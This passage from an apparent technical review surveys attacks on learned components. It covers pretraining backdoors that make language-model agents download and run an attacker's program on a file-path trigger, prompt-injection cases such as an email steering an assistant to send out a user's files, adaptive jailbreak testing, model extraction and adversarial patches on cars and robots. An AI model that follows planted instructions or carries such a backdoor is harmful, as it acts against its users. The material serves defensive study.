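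The planted behaviour in this study is harmful in itself, because a patient or doctor could act on a wrong answer to an ordinary question. It's also easier to check than a backdoor, because a tester who asks about the right drug will see the error. Alber and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. This can catch false facts from any cause if the database covers the topic.

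### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu and colleagues tried to plant a more dangerous backdoor by poisoning the public text used in pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download a program from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time, even years after the model's release.

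The experiment compared two kinds of poison. The first imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. The second consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as notes on a software update, that mentioned the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. The experiment also tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers.

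At 0.1% of the training text, documents that stated the rule as a fact worked far better than imitated conversations. With the file-path trigger, the largest model trained on those documents produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests, and in 50.9% of single tries. The figures for the imitated conversations were 3.2% and 0.1%. The backdoor survived all later training, which used only clean examples. On ordinary requests, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests.

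With the rare string, success was much lower and fell sharply when Hu and colleagues used less poison. The table shows single runs of the largest model after all its training.

| Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Requests with the command at least once in 32 tries | Single tries with the command |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
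| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |

Hu and colleagues attribute the slightly higher result for 2,500 documents to chance. With 250 documents, the command did not appear in any combination of model and trigger they report.

Their documents were short, about 200 tokens on average, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as the 250 documents that reliably caused gibberish in the earlier experiment. Similar amounts of poison therefore had very different effects. The harmful behaviour may be harder to learn than gibberish. The gibberish models also didn't go through the long clean training that turned Hu's models into agents, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

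Poisoning 0.1% of a hypothetical training set of 10 trillion tokens would take 50 million documents of this length. But a model hundreds of times larger than those tested might need a much smaller share, because larger models were consistently easier to backdoor at the same share. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they couldn't afford to train one. The results also varied a lot between runs. For the middle-sized model with the file-path trigger, the attack's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

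### Backdoors that cannot feasibly be detected

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some cases no practical test of a model will find a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly builds in a backdoor that gets any application approved if a few minor details are changed, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and sells this service to customers.

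A crude backdoor might approve any application whose last eight digits match the result of a secret calculation on the rest of the form. Random test applications would match about once in 100 million. But a bank employee who worked out the calculation from a few doctored forms could find and use the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues replace the secret calculation with a digital signature. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code is valid. The company builds only the checking step into the model. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored model and the honest one give different answers. Even someone who has seen many doctored applications can't produce a new one. The construction works for any model, but the proof covers only testers who send inputs and look at the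 outputs. A tester who can read the model's internals might spot the signature check.

A second construction hides the backdoor even from people who have all the parameters and training data. The company uses the agreed training method and data but rigs the random numbers the method relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for two simple kinds of model, one based on random features and one a neural network with a single hidden layer. They have no such proof for the large transformers behind today's chatbots.

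Both proofs depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, mainly that certain mathematical problems take too long for any computer to solve. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but attackers who could break digital signatures would have easier ways to steal from a bank. A more important limitation is that the attacker has to train the model. Someone who only plants documents on the web controls neither the model's code nor its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by data poisoning would probably fail their strict test, because statistical methods can detect traces of the poison. Their result therefore matters most to companies that buy or download models from suppliers they don't trust.

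The bank could ask the supplier to prove that it trained the model properly. The proof would have to cover the random numbers used in training, and producing it takes far more computation than the training itself. It also wouldn't help if the supplier designed the training. Adding random noise to inputs, as in randomised smoothing, can disable a backdoor, but only if the bank knows roughly how much the attacker changes them.

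### Provenance records and filtering

Provenance records show where each piece of training data came from, so developers can favour trusted sources and remove a bad one later. They are less useful when a trusted source changes hands, as happens when someone buys a lapsed domain. Carlini and colleagues suggested that dataset lists include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the image does, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted this. But images also change for innocent reasons, such as resizing. By August 2022, 183 million images in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals, so a strict check would discard almost half the collection. Hashes also can't detect images that were already poisoned when the list was made. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed taking snapshots in random order, or waiting long enough for volunteers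 to undo bad edits.

Filtering means searching the data for poison and removing it before training. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly everything, since a small number of poisoned documents can be enough. The share a filter must catch depends on how many documents the attacker can plant. In Souly's experiment, 250 documents worked and 100 did not, so a filter that removed 60% of the 250 would have stopped the attack. The filter would have to remove 96% of 2,500 planted documents, or 99.6% of 25,000.

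Some poison is also easier to detect. A filter for low-quality text should catch several hundred random tokens in a row, but it's much less likely to catch a technical note that mentions an unusual file path. A stricter filter would also throw out odd but harmless text, which is common on the web. Searching for the trigger itself may not work either, because later researchers have planted backdoors whose triggers never appear in the training data.

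### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation protects federated learning by replacing the average of the devices' updates with a statistic that a few extreme values can't move far, such as the median. Suppose nine honest devices each send an update that raises a parameter by 0.1, and a malicious one sends −10. The average is −0.91, so one device reverses the change, but the median is still 0.1.

A careful attacker avoids extreme values. Suppose seven honest devices send 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 and 0.16, and three malicious ones all send 0.04. The median falls from 0.10 to 0.07, although every malicious value matches one from an honest device. The attacker can repeat this in every round. *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks* (2024) cites attacks from 2020 and 2021 designed specifically to target robust aggregation.

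The method works best when honest devices send similar updates. If each device sees different data, honest updates vary more, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. The server may also ignore an honest device just because its data are unusual. No such statistic can help when most devices are malicious, as in the test behind Ferrag's headline result.

### Trigger search

A defender can examine the trained model for signs of a trigger. One way to do this for an image classifier is to search, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any picture to that class. If a tiny yellow square is enough to produce "speed limit" while every other class requires a large patch, the square is probably a trigger.

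Language models are harder to search because a trigger can be any string of text. With 100 possible characters, there are 10²⁰ strings of ten characters. Defenders can narrow the search by looking for suspicious neurons or following gradients, but they usually also have to guess what the backdoor does in order to recognise it. Researchers have also used triggers that are more abstract than a fixed string, such as a writing style, a sentence structure and the mention of future events.

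### Retraining on clean data

Further training on clean examples sometimes removes a backdoor. In one of Souly's experiments, a model that had learned to comply with harmful requests lost the behaviour almost completely after 100,000 clean examples. In another, 50 to 100 examples greatly weakened the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples showed the model answering German questions in English, nearly the opposite of the planted behaviour. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose examples that counter it so directly.

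Later results are less encouraging. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean fine-tuning reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter agent model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. A backdoor designed to survive retraining still worked 80% of the time in the larger model and 74% in the smaller. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) put a backdoor in the search component of an AI system, then tried to remove it by training on 27,500 clean examples, with and without first deleting 30% of the component's parameters. The component still performed much worse when the trigger was present, and longer training didn't reliably help.

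Hu and colleagues suggest that the backdoor survived clean training because that training taught their agents how to use commands but included nothing that contradicted the planted rule about file paths. Retraining probably works best when it covers the situation that triggers the backdoor, but the attacker can choose one that the developers are unlikely to think of.

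## What other attacks does a learned component allow?

Besides evasion and poisoning, attackers can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model reads so that the model follows them. They can also extract information from a model, such as its parameters, a copy of its behaviour or private facts from its training data. The best models now resist most prompt injections, but nobody has a complete fix. One defence against training data leaks has a mathematical guarantee, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate.

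### How an email can give orders to an assistant

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that can read her email, open her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise her unread email. The assistant's software passes the developer's instructions, her request and the text of every unread message to a language model as one sequence of tokens. In one of the messages, a stranger asks the assistant to send the worker's tax documents to an outside address.

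The model predicts one token at a time from all the text so far, and the stranger's tokens go through the same attention calculation as the developer's. Developers put markers between the parts of the text and train models to give the developer's instructions priority. But the model has learned this priority only from examples, so unusual wording can get past it. If the model treats the stranger's request as part of its task, it writes a command to send the files. The software carries out the command because the assistant has permission to send files. The model then writes the summary and may leave out the stranger's message.

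OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a nearly identical hypothetical example and a real one from the company's own testing. In the test, a planted email contained instructions for OpenAI's browser agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter.

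These prompt injections are indirect because the attacker never uses the assistant. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) shows an example in which a user gets an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A poorly written website pastes whatever a visitor types in the "surname" box into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL there may be able to read or change the whole database. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats the surname only as a value and never runs it as a command.

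In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing these similar-looking attacks is dangerous because it leads security staff to expect the same kind of fix. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such difference to enforce. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

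He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its special privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may gain access to every tool the model can use, and keep language models out of systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

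His argument rests on how today's models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. It also applies mainly to the model itself, and he recommends that designers rely on the ordinary software around it, which can still enforce some separation. He also worries about timing, because companies are now adding language models to most applications much as they once added databases to websites. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases, and safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches.

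### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence only against a fixed list of known injections, but attackers can adapt their wording to the defence, much as they do in evasion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against adaptive attackers, both automated and human. Some defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get round a model's restrictions. In their original evaluations, most of the defences had let through almost no attacks, but the adaptive attackers broke most of them more than 90% of the time. For example, spotlighting marks the untrusted parts of a prompt, such as the text of an email, to discourage the model from following instructions in them. Known injections succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95%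 of the time.

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and hid it from the user. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an assistant checking for urgent email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

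About 3% of the attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to cause. Real attackers usually have to guess both, but they can spread an attack over several turns, which the competition did not allow.

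Attackers can also try more than once, and the table shows how their success rates rise with the number of attempts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). Only the last two rows use the same test.

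| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual rate was 78.6%, which suggests that the attacker could not succeed on some tasks, whatever it tried. Additional safeguards lowered the rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed, so a single score for a model is a poor guide to how it will behave in a particular product.

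### What developers now claim

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to online scams and said it would keep finding new attacks and defending against them. To find them, it trained an attacking model that tries an injection on a simulated agent, reads the agent's reasoning and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains its browser agent to resist the attacks that worked.

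Anthropic's claims in 2026 were more optimistic. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic says Opus 5 is nearly immune to prompt injection in Anthropic's own software, and that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, attacks could still succeed up to about 2% of the time. Google likewise says it has made Gemini 4 Argon resilient to prompt injection, according to Hindustan Times' *AI and cybersecurity weekly*.

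Gray Swan's newer model safety tracker supports part of these claims. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose parameters anyone can download, failed 94.3% of the time. This gap matters to manufacturers because a company that wants to run a model on its own hardware usually needs a downloadable one.

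A rate of 2% can still be too high for a widely used product. If an attacker sent 15 different messages to each of 10,000 users and the rate held, about 200 attacks would succeed. The number would probably be lower in practice, since the attacker wouldn't know what each user had asked the assistant to do.

### Limiting what the model can do

Another approach is to assume that some injections will fool the model and to restrict what it can do afterwards. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The stranger in the email example has no right to open the office worker's files, so after reading the stranger's message, the assistant can still write a summary but can't open or send files.

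This rule also blocks useful work, such as paying an invoice that arrived by email. A more flexible design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails but has no tools. If the user asks to send a file to an address given in an email, the second model finds the address. Ordinary software labels the address as untrusted and checks a policy before sending anything. An injection can make the second model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program.

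CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant. It works poorly when the user wants the assistant to do whatever an email asks, because the first model can't write the program in advance. An injection can still make a summary false. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a Microsoft design, FIDES, that also labels data and tracks where they go, a method called information-flow control.

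There is some evidence that such designs resist attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with injections that a language model rewrote to get past them. Some defences still gave protection, especially those with system-level restrictions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) agrees that injection is a problem of what the agent is authorised to do, but calls confidence in these designs premature because most of their tests have used fixed lists of attacks. A guarantee like CaMeL's also depends on somebody writing the right policies.

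Many products also ask the user to confirm risky actions. Google uses this as one of several layers of defence, according to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Multi-Layered Defenses to Secure GenAI from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). Confirmation works only if the user reads each request carefully, but people who see many requests tend to approve them out of habit.

### Extracting a model's parameters

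In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to a model, records the outputs and uses them to reconstruct the model. The sign camera described earlier calculates *s* = 3*r* + 2*o* − 2.5 from redness *r* and octagon match *o*. If an online service returned this score, three queries would reveal all three parameters:

| *r* | *o* | Score | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.5 | The constant is −2.5 |
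| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | The weight on *r* is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | The weight on *o* is −0.5 + 2.5 = 2 |

If the service returned only "stop sign" or "other", the attacker would look for points where the answer flips. By halving the search interval with each query, the attacker can locate one such point to within a millionth in 20 queries, and two points determine the whole boundary. The attacker can't tell whether the parameters are 3, 2 and −2.5 or 6, 4 and −5, but both versions always give the same answer. Hiding the score raises the number of queries needed from three to about 40.

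Neural networks take far more queries to extract. *Security researchers develop first-ever functional defense against cyberattacks on AI models* (Cohen) describes attacks that look for inputs at which a single neuron switches on or off, then work through the network layer by layer. Some of these attacks need only the predicted labels. They all depend on telling neurons apart, so researchers at North Carolina State University trained networks whose neurons have similar parameters. *AI Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* (Shipman, 2025) calls this the first working defence.

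Attackers have recovered only part of large commercial models this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues extracted the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. That layer is a small part of each model, so the researchers could not run a copy. They used detailed probability information that the service returned. OpenAI and Google restricted access to this information after the researchers warned them.

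### The dispute over distillation

A competitor can copy much of a model's behaviour by training another model on its answers, without recovering any parameters. This is called distillation. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which is not many for a busy programmer, so a per-account limit would have done little to prevent the collection. In the same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence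 developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

US security agencies made the same accusation in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

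China rejects the allegations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The legal position is unclear. Creating fraudulent accounts breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation counts as theft if nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. Critics add that American developers face accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

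The companies' main countermeasure is to reveal less detail. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is especially useful for training a copy. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers collect. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

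These are the companies' own measurements, and a company can only count the copying it detects. Tom's Hardware notes that foreign developers also buy records of conversations other people had through legitimate accounts. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, which could also harm a legitimate customer suspected by mistake.

### Membership inference

Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, which can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's record was used also learns that the person has HIV.

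Models are often more confident about examples they trained on. An attacker can therefore infer whether a record was in the training data by comparing the model's confidence on that record with its usual confidence on unfamiliar ones. To estimate what is usual, Shokri and colleagues trained "shadow" models in 2017 on similar data, knowing which records they had included. They then tested the attack on models they had trained on 10,000 shopping records using Google's and Amazon's commercial services. It was right 94% of the time for the Google model and 74% for the Amazon one, compared with 50% for guessing.

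Those scores apply when half the candidates were in the training data. If only 1% were, and the attack was 94% accurate for members and non-members alike, only about 14% of the people it identified as members would be members.

Returning only a label gives the attacker less information but doesn't stop every attack. Training on more data with fewer repetitions also helps, because the model's outputs then differ less between records that were in the training data and records that weren't. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that existing attacks did barely better than chance on most language models trained on The Pile. The risk is probably higher for a small medical model trained many times on the same few thousand patients.

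### Memorised text

Language models can also repeat passages from their training data word for word. An attacker can find these passages by having the model generate a lot of text and picking out what it produces with unusual confidence. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found that 604 were memorised. One contained a person's name, email address and phone number. The one-third rate does not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers selected the outputs most likely to be memorised.

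Models are more likely to memorise passages that appear many times. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing duplicates from the training data made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. Removing duplicates doesn't help with a secret that the model memorised from a single document. Developers can also block outputs that match the training data, but such a filter can miss a passage with a few words changed.

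### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model. Suppose *D* and *D*′ are two sets of training data that differ in one record, and M is a training method that involves some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

Pr[M(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

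With a small ε, the developer is almost equally likely to end up with the same model whether or not a person's record was included. The term δ allows for a very small chance that the guarantee fails. If δ is zero and each record has a 50% chance of being in the data, no membership inference attack can be right more often than e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε):

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
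| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

Real attacks usually fall far short of these limits, so training with an ε of 8 can still help in practice, even though the guarantee is weak.

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how they adjust the parameters during training. They calculate a separate gradient for each example, shorten any that exceed a fixed length, add them up and add random noise. Shortening the gradients limits how much any single example can change the parameters, and the noise hides the remaining effect. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, especially about rare cases. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters and an ε of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but said that privately trained models were still only about as useful as non-private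 ones from five years earlier.

The guarantee covers one record, and developers have to decide what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so a fact that appears in many sequences has less protection. If a patient has 20 scans in the training data and each has an ε of 0.1, the guarantee for the patient as a whole weakens to an ε of 2. Differential privacy doesn't protect against prompt injection or against someone copying the model's general behaviour.

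### Which attacks matter most in other technologies?

Prompt injection is probably the most serious of these attacks for a product that contains a language model, reads text from outsiders and can act on its own. An example is a building manager's AI assistant that reads repair requests and can unlock doors. Prompt injection doesn't apply to a sign classifier, which takes no instructions. The risk depends at least as much on the product's permissions as on the model, so a manufacturer can reduce it by limiting those permissions, without waiting for a better model.

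Leaks of training data matter most in medical devices and home sensors, where the data are private and often come from few people. Distillation is mainly a commercial problem, although a copy that lacks the original's safeguards can also be dangerous.

Parameter extraction is a bigger concern for a device than for an online service. Anthropic can ban an account, but a carmaker can't stop someone who has bought the car from showing its camera as many pictures as they like. The owner may also be able to read the model directly from a memory chip. A good copy makes it easier to prepare evasion attacks on other cars of the same type.

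## What happens when the attacked model runs a vehicle, a medical device or a factory?

If an attacked model runs a machine, its wrong answer can become a wrong movement or treatment. Whether this happens depends heavily on the rest of the machine. When researchers put stickers on road signs to hide the signs from four commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car had no effect. Robots that a model controls directly were much easier to disrupt. In one test, a printed patch lowered a robot's success at a simple task from 72% to 12%. For medical devices and factories, the UK review lists possible harms but gives no success rates.

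### From the sensor to the brakes

A car that brakes for stop signs has a camera, a model that detects signs in each picture, conventional software that decides what to do, and brakes. An automatic insulin pump has a similar chain, with a glucose sensor, a model that predicts the patient's blood sugar, software that sets the dose, and a motor that delivers it. Each component can pass on an error or stop it.

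Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures a second. If the model misreads one picture, the error lasts a thirtieth of a second, in which a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 45 centimetres. Decision software that waits for five matching readings will ignore that error. But a sticker stays on the sign, so it can make the model misread every picture.

The sticker also reaches the model without network access. Breaking into the car's computer usually requires a connection, a password or a flaw in the code. With a sticker, the attacker changes the scene, and the car's own camera delivers the altered input. The resulting harm can also be permanent, since a collision or a dose of insulin can't be corrected later like a wrong label in a photo library.

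### Stickers on road signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether stickers that hide signs from academic AI models also hide them from cars people can buy. They used four recent car models from best-selling US brands, of which one recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both.

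The researchers couldn't see inside the cars' software, so they designed the stickers on two freely available detectors and counted on them to fool the cars' software too. They chose three published attacks that had already fooled models they weren't designed on, with an average reported success rate of 51.6%. They then drove each car past the signs at 5 miles an hour on a car park roof, three times for each combination.

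The cars recognised every clean sign. Only two of the 30 combinations hid a sign. Both involved the stop sign and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. One of the successful attacks had a reported transfer rate of 18.9%. The attack with the highest reported rate, 89.8%, failed in every run, although its inventors had fooled a commercial car with it.

Three runs are a small sample, and a sticker that works 30% of the time would fail in all three about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts all sales by five brands, and for four of those brands they tested only one model. They also tested only stickers that hide a sign, not ones that turn a stop sign into a speed limit.

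The test measured whether the dashboard displayed the sign, not whether the car braked. If sign recognition only advises the driver, a driver who is watching the road will still see the stop sign despite the stickers, but that protection is lost if the car acts on the sign by itself.

A second source of information could also help. A map may list the stop sign, and laser sensors can detect a sign's shape, though they can't easily read what is printed on it. Maps can't be why the stickers failed in these tests, because no map includes temporary signs on a car-park roof. For 12 of the 13 brands known to offer sign recognition, including all those tested, Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the system uses anything except the camera.

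### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. They placed a sign in each car's view for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from one picture to the next, typically drops it within three seconds.

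To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, a sticker has to work during the whole approach. A fake sign only has to work once. Suppose the approach has *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, and the attack succeeds in each stretch with probability *f*. The chances of fooling the car are then

hiding a real sign: *f*ᵐ

creating a fake sign: 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

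If *f* is 0.5 and *m* is 5, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and creates a fake one 97% of the time. The design that protects the car against hidden signs therefore exposes it to fake ones. A driver may ignore a fake speed limit on the dashboard, but a car that brakes for it could be hit from behind.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to published attacks. One attack, designed with full knowledge of the model, hid the stop sign in 56.8% of pictures on average. It worked almost every time from more than 20 metres away, but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Allowing for the car's memory, it had an estimated 6.6% chance of hiding the sign from the car. Another research team's published attacks, when transferred to other models, had estimated success rates of 12.4% for hiding signs and 64.2% for creating fake ones.

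The formula treats the stretches as independent, but they probably aren't. A sticker that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 18 metres too, so the true chance of hiding a sign may be higher than the estimate. The cars in the road tests also had far more time to detect the sign because they were moving slowly. At 5 miles an hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with about three seconds at 35 miles an hour.

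Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every sticker and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Manufacturers don't publish their software, so outsiders can only guess at the other reasons.

### Robots under a model's direct control

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", into movements of a robot's joints. There may be little conventional software between the model and the motors to stop errors.

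*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) tested a printed patch on a real robot, with 50 trials per condition. The robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. In this gray-box attack, the attacker needed some information from inside the model and a recording of the first moments of the task.

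*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested two models, RDT and Pi0, on a physical robot called Aloha. The attack was 82–84% as effective on the robot as in simulation.

| Task | Model | Success without attack | Success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grab a roller | RDT | 55% | 23% |
| Grab a roller | Pi0 | 76% | 36% |
| Adjust a bottle | RDT | 65% | 28% |
| Adjust a bottle | Pi0 | 72% | 35% |

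Some headline figures are misleading because the robots often failed even without an attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for a white-box attack on the model OpenVLA in a standard set of simulated tasks. A black-box version succeeded 86.0% of the time with simulated patches and 79.3% with physical ones. An attack counted as a success if the robot failed its task, but the robot also failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. The attack pattern itself therefore added about 40 to 47 percentage points in the black-box tests. A rival black-box method succeeded 42.3% and 39.3% of the time, about the same as the harmless patch.

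The same work includes a demonstration on a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, continued when someone removed it, and stopped again when it came back. This is better evidence that the patch controlled the arm than a failed task would be, because a robot can fail for many reasons.

Additional cameras offer some protection. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* reports that success fell by only 14.3–18.6% when just one camera could see the adversarial object. But the cameras all feed one model, so they are not independent checks. An attacker may also be able to put the object where several cameras can see it.

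Factories often surround robots with interlocks, simple mechanisms that block a dangerous action even if the main software commands it. A typical interlock cuts the power when somebody opens the gate to the robot's cage. Interlocks can limit where an arm goes and how hard it pushes, but they can't make it finish its task. They also don't protect against the attack on the Franka arm, because the attacker wanted the arm to stop. Stopping is harmless when a robot is handling a slice of bread, but it can cause harm when the robot is lifting a patient.

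### Brain–computer interfaces

Some brain–computer interfaces use electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, and others read the electrical activity of muscles. Their commands may steer a wheelchair or move an artificial hand.

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (2019), Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who calculates a change for one stretch of brain signal has to record all of it first, and by then it is too late to alter it. Their solution was a universal perturbation, a single pattern like those used on pictures, and it often works on more than one model.

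The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) identifies two other practical problems for attackers. The pattern may have to differ for each electrode, and it may have to start at exactly the right moment. According to the review, a backdoor was the most practical attack at the time because it avoids all these difficulties. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020) describes a backdoor triggered by a short, repeated electrical pulse. The attacker plants the pulse in a few training recordings and later adds it to the user's signal.

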